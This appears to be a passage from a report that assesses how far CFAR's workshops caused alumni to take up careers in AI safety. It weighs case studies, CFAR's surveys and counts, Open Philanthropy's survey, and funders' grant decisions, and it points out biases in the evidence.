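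Arbital, a start-up that built a website for discussing complicated subjects such as existential risk, had a team of four, all CFAR alumni. Yudkowsky had the idea in 2014, and Alexei Andreev took it on the next year. Andreev was a game designer when he attended a pilot workshop in 2011. He then worked at Google to earn money to donate, mainly to MIRI, and left in 2014 for start-ups. He thought he could have taken each of these steps without CFAR, though perhaps later. His co-founder, Eric Rogstad, guessed that without the workshop he attended in 2014 he would have been in an ordinary software job, giving a tenth of his income to charity. Meeting people who worked directly on existential risk had made such work seem like a real option for him.

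### Open Philanthropy and Anthropic

In the summer of 2017, CFAR interviewed some of the alumni it thought were having the most impact and wrote profiles of 22 of them, including people at Open Philanthropy, DeepMind's safety team and CHAI. CFAR did not publish the names of those at Open Philanthropy, and it kept the profiles private because they contained personal information. All 22 had attended CFAR programs, and CFAR left out anyone whose impact came mainly from working at CFAR. Galef's public connection with Open Philanthropy was funding for a project, not a job there.

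CFAR published its last count of alumni in December 2019, when 38 of the 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the DeepMind and OpenAI alignment teams had attended some kind of workshop. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so the count doesn't show how many alumni work there. Some of the 38 may since have moved to Anthropic, but CFAR did not publish their names, and its staff page doesn't mention the company.

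## How far CFAR caused these careers

Thirty-eight safety researchers attended a CFAR workshop, but nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise, so any claim that CFAR caused a career requires an estimate. For its January 2017 case studies, CFAR asked alumni, including four who had become researchers at MIRI, to guess what they would have done without CFAR.

### Four researchers at MIRI

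Benya Fallenstein had collaborated with MIRI while studying at the University of Vienna. MIRI had discussed hiring her full-time, but she could hardly bear the idea and found it hard to say why. Shortly after her workshop in July 2013, she discussed the problem with a CFAR staff member, using goal factoring and other techniques. She worked out why leaving her doctorate felt so bad, saw that the drawbacks were fixable, and planned a move to MIRI that suited her. CFAR doesn't estimate how likely she was to join anyway. But her account includes a specific obstacle and the conversation that removed it, which makes it more persuasive than a general feeling of having benefited.

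Fallenstein's arrival also affected other people's careers. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director when CFAR wrote up these cases, said that MIRI hired him in 2014 because she had asked about him. He expected that without her he would have taken at least a couple more years to get involved.

Before her CFAR workshop in January 2015, Jessica Taylor already belonged to the Bay Area rationality community and planned to do machine-learning research at Google. She spent much of the workshop on her choice of career, decided on MIRI, and started there in August. She thought that without the workshop she would more likely than not have joined eventually, though later, and saw a 10 to 50 percent chance that she never would have. In 2021 Taylor published a critical account of MIRI and CFAR. Her estimate could still be right, since a workshop can cause a career that someone later criticizes. But CFAR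 collected the estimate while she worked at MIRI, and it counted a job at MIRI as a success.

Scott Garrabrant had made progress on some of MIRI's research problems as a graduate student before he attended MSFP in 2015. He had a year of his doctorate left and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoctoral position in combinatorics. After the program he finished the doctorate in five months and joined MIRI in December. He guessed that without the program he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoc. Even a half-year delay could have mattered, because Garrabrant was mainly responsible for MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Soares considered logical induction MIRI's most important result in five years.

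Patrick LaVictoire attended a CFAR workshop in 2012, when he was deciding between academia and data science. It helped him choose Silicon Valley. It also deepened his friendships with people around MIRI, which led him to MIRI's research workshops, a joint paper and, in 2015, a job there. He thought CFAR had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30 percent to about 60, though he didn't expect to be especially well calibrated on such questions.

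Taylor's and LaVictoire's numbers are not directly comparable. Taylor took it as given that she had joined and estimated the chance that she wouldn't have without CFAR. LaVictoire compared his chances of joining with and without CFAR. By his estimates, out of a hundred people in his position, sixty would join MIRI with CFAR and thirty would join without it. If CFAR put off nobody who would otherwise have joined, half of the sixty joined because of it. LaVictoire's figures therefore imply a chance of about 50 percent that he would not have joined without CFAR, which is the top of Taylor's range.

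A changed career also does less for a field if the employer would otherwise have hired somebody else. Soares thought this seldom applied to MIRI between 2013 and 2016, because suitable people were so scarce that if any one of its researchers had not joined, MIRI would most likely have had a smaller team.

All four had some connection with MIRI or the community around it before they attended. By their own accounts, they were already close to the field, and CFAR either settled their decision to enter it or sped it up. CFAR also picked these cases to illustrate its impact, so its effect on a typical alumnus in AI safety was probably smaller.

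### The survey of 2017

CFAR also tried to count such effects among all its alumni. It sent them a survey in May 2016 and an expanded version in June 2017, asking whether CFAR had increased their positive impact on the world and what they were doing differently. CFAR then reviewed the answers by hand and credited a person with an "increase in expected impact" if their current path was high-impact, it was substantially better than their old path, and CFAR had played a significant role in the change. For donors, the threshold was $5,000 to effective charities, or a plan to give 5 percent of their income.

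Of 894 alumni, 159 met the criteria, or 18 percent. CFAR sorted them by their main type of work:

| Main type of work | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Donations | 32 |
| On the way to a career in technical AI safety | 28 |
| Other careers in effective altruism | 27 |
| Effective altruism and AI organizations, except MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| Working at or with MIRI | 15 |
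| CFAR and its summer programs for students | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

Few of the 159 held a post in AI safety. The 28 on their way to a technical career had taken concrete steps but did not yet have a job in the field or a record of relevant work. The 19 at other organizations included people at DeepMind and OpenAI, but also at GiveWell. Even if all 19 had worked on AI safety, they and the MIRI group would total 34 people, about 4 percent of alumni.

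Roughly half the alumni didn't answer the survey, and CFAR counted almost all of them as unaffected. It did the same with about a quarter of those who answered, because they gave too little information. Both choices lower the total. If the alumni who didn't answer had benefited as often as those who did, the share counted as affected would be nearer 36 percent. But people who felt that CFAR had changed their lives were presumably more likely to answer.

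Other features of the survey could make the total too high. Alumni judged CFAR's influence on themselves, and CFAR, which had an interest in the result, then judged whether that influence was significant. The survey also had no comparison group of similar people who never attended. This is a serious gap because the people who benefited were already unusual. Among alumni whom CFAR knew to have been involved in effective altruism or the rationality community beforehand, 32 percent met the criteria, compared with 14 percent of the others. CFAR acknowledged a similar problem with alumni who came back to volunteer or attend alumni workshops. They did much better than the rest, but enthusiasm might explain both their return and their success.

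The same difficulty affects CFAR's most striking result, that its AI programs did about 3.3 times as much good per participant as mainline workshops. CFAR rated the size of each person's increase from 0.1 to 10. Many people had attended several programs, and CFAR couldn't easily tell which one had helped, so it calculated the ratio in two ways and published the average. Suppose a woman attended a mainline workshop and then MSFP, and CFAR rated her increase at 6. The first method would credit each program with the full 6, and it gave a ratio of 3.7. The second would credit only the mainline workshop, because she attended it first, and it gave a ratio of 2.9.

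Neither calculation adjusts for who attended. MSFP was meant for people who already wanted to do alignment research, and CFAR gave its highest ratings, on average, to people at MIRI and similar organizations. So a program full of future MIRI researchers could score well even if it had helped each of them no more than a mainline workshop would have.

### The interviews

CFAR asked 29 alumni for a twenty-minute interview, choosing people it might plausibly have influenced. Two declined or never replied, and CFAR dropped five more because it seemed to have had little effect on their paths, which left 22 profiles. Those five were nearly one in five of the 27 who agreed, even though CFAR had picked them as likely successes. Because CFAR dropped them, the profiles can show how it helped people but not how often.

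The interviewers asked what "counterfactual you" would be doing in a world without CFAR. This was a clever way to reduce flattery, because people tend to say yes when an organization asks whether it helped them, but they also like to think they would have done something worthwhile without it. The interviewers also asked about other influences, so that people would not think only about CFAR. These questions still can't get a reliable answer from someone who doesn't know what she would have done.

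Twelve of the 22 worked on AI safety, nine of them on technical problems. All twelve knew of the subject before they attended, and for eight it was already a major focus. Some had collaborated with MIRI. So CFAR did not introduce any of the twelve to AI safety, though it may have made them more likely to act on what they knew. Some told CFAR that they had become more willing to consider unusual options, such as graduating from university early, or could now take the risk of extinction seriously without feeling overwhelmed. For four of the nine who did technical work, an AI-focused program was CFAR's greatest influence on them, although only about a ninth of its programs had that focus. CFAR had also recognized most of the 22 as especially promising when they first came, and such people often do well without a workshop.

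CFAR's influence is also hard to separate from that of the community around it. Ben Hoffman, one of the alumni in the January case studies, wrote about existential risk and had recently spent several months researching AI. He thought he would otherwise have taken a job in something like finance and donated part of his pay. He attributed about 20 percent of the changes in his thinking that led to his work directly to CFAR, and another 40 percent to the wider rationality community. CFAR had helped shape that community and brought him into closer contact with it, so its share could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent.

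CFAR itself noted that someone who would have done important work, but did something less useful because of CFAR, would probably not appear among its highest-impact alumni. The survey has the same gap, since it counted increases in impact but did not subtract decreases. A student who gave up a good doctorate after a workshop and achieved little afterwards would count as zero.

### The count of 2019

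In December 2019, CFAR counted 66 technical alignment researchers at the five organizations, of whom 38 (58 percent) were alumni. CFAR wrote that workshops seemed to have had "some non-trivial causal role" in at least 15 of the 66 careers, or 23 percent of the researchers and 39 percent of the alumni.

The 58 percent shows that CFAR had reached a large part of a small field, but not whether people attended a workshop before they took their jobs. CFAR held a workshop for MIRI researchers in November 2017, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, and it later ran one at the Future of Humanity Institute that included members of the institute's new research program. Anyone who first encountered CFAR at one of these events was already in the field.

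The 23 percent is a modest claim about causes. A workshop would qualify if it brought someone to MIRI six months early, or if the person would never have considered the subject without it. If Taylor's range of 10 to 50 percent held for all fifteen, as few as one or two of them, or as many as seven or eight, would not have had the job without CFAR. The others would have got there anyway, some of them later. This is only an illustration, because CFAR did not publish estimates for the fifteen.

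When CFAR applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for reducing existential risk, it counted 24 graduates who had gone on to work on AI safety. The fund's *August 2019* (2019) grant report lists sixteen at MIRI, three on OpenAI's safety team, two at CHAI, and one each at Ought, Open Philanthropy and DeepMind. CFAR's influence is most plausible at MIRI, where it helped run the recruiting, and the evidence that it affected careers elsewhere in the field is thin.

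CFAR acknowledged that even in the clearest cases, neither its staff nor the participants were good at predicting what would have happened if they had never met. It planned to hire someone to help gather and analyse data, and to set up an outside board that would publish reports on its progress. It also guessed that about half of its impact came from things other than career changes, such as better reasoning about existential risk, which a count of jobs would miss.

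### A survey that CFAR did not run

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people whose careers it and its advisers considered especially promising. Most worked on, or were interested in, problems affecting the long-term future, including AI safety and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy reported that 217 of the 242 people invited answered. The survey took two or three hours.

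Open Philanthropy's survey is better evidence than CFAR's own because CFAR did not choose the respondents, who were also asked about other influences. Open Philanthropy first asked them to name the four things that had most increased their expected impact, without showing them a list, so they could name a parent or a university friend. It then asked them to rate 34 organizations, writings and discussion groups as having helped or hindered them.

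Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* puts CFAR in a "second tier" of influences with OpenAI and LessWrong. CFAR did as well as the leaders on some measures and worse on others. The leaders included the careers service 80,000 Hours, the Future of Humanity Institute, local and university groups, and the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. CFAR's ranking may understate the effect of its joint programs with MIRI, because Open Philanthropy gave MIRI half the credit when people named AIRCS or MSFP among their main influences.

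Respondents also reported negative effects more often for organizations and writings associated with the rationality community than for others, though there were exceptions, and Rose did not give CFAR's own results. He warned that the survey captured mainly success stories, so people whom CFAR had driven away from the field would be missing here too. Most of the effects it recorded probably dated from 2015 to 2018, when CFAR was busy, which may have made CFAR look better compared with newer organizations.

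### What the funders concluded

In July 2016 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years despite doubts about how well CFAR was run. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* describes CFAR's management and operations as below the standard it normally expected, with only limited improvement in two years. The possible exception was MSFP, which Open Philanthropy understood to have been relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI. Open Philanthropy found this recruiting hard to value when it made the grant. After it finished evaluating MIRI, it substantially lowered its estimate of the recruiting's value, though it remained quite unsure.

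Open Philanthropy accepted that CFAR had probably helped MIRI hire people but doubted how much that achieved. It also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people without a background in AI or machine learning. Its evidence was not fully independent, since its belief that CFAR had played a significant role in founding the Future of Life Institute came from conversations with CFAR and comments by Max Tegmark.

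The grant gave CFAR a reason to count changed careers. Before deciding on a renewal, Open Philanthropy planned to check whether CFAR had published measures of its impact, especially significant changes in its alumni's plans. CFAR published its survey and interview results in December 2017, and a month later Open Philanthropy granted it another $1 million over two years. This doesn't mean that CFAR shaded its results, and the report was candid about its limits. The renewal stated more explicitly that Open Philanthropy would judge CFAR mainly on whether it provided adequate evidence that its programs improved people's careers.

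In February 2020 Open Philanthropy made a final "exit grant" of $375,000, meant to cover about a year of CFAR's operations. Open Philanthropy gave no reason in its announcement for ending its support. CFAR may have failed the test set for it in 2018, but Open Philanthropy could also have left because of its doubts about MIRI or a change in its own priorities.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, Oliver Habryka explained why he had recommended a $150,000 grant to CFAR. He thought its introductory workshops had spread good norms of reasoning, made some people already working on existential risk much more effective, and drawn passive members of the community into close friendships with people in the field. He was less sure of CFAR's future, because the founding staff had left or, he believed, stepped back, and those who remained seemed less interested in the introductory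 workshops. He recommended the grant partly because CFAR had skipped its usual fundraiser and might otherwise have had to let staff go.

Habryka ran LessWrong, which received operational support from CFAR, and he disclosed that this technically made him a CFAR employee. He recommended another $150,000 in August, but a private donor paid it. The August report also described Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* as very likely the most important recruitment tool for productive alignment researchers. Anyone who read the book before attending a workshop had at least two possible reasons for entering the field.

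Habryka found CFAR unusually difficult to assess because it deliberately avoided simple measures of success. He saw some sense in this, since people learn to game any measure that brings them money, but he thought CFAR took it too far. He relied instead on his trust in Salamon and CFAR's culture, and on having made many of his own best strategic decisions at its events. He thought this evidence probably wouldn't convince anyone else.
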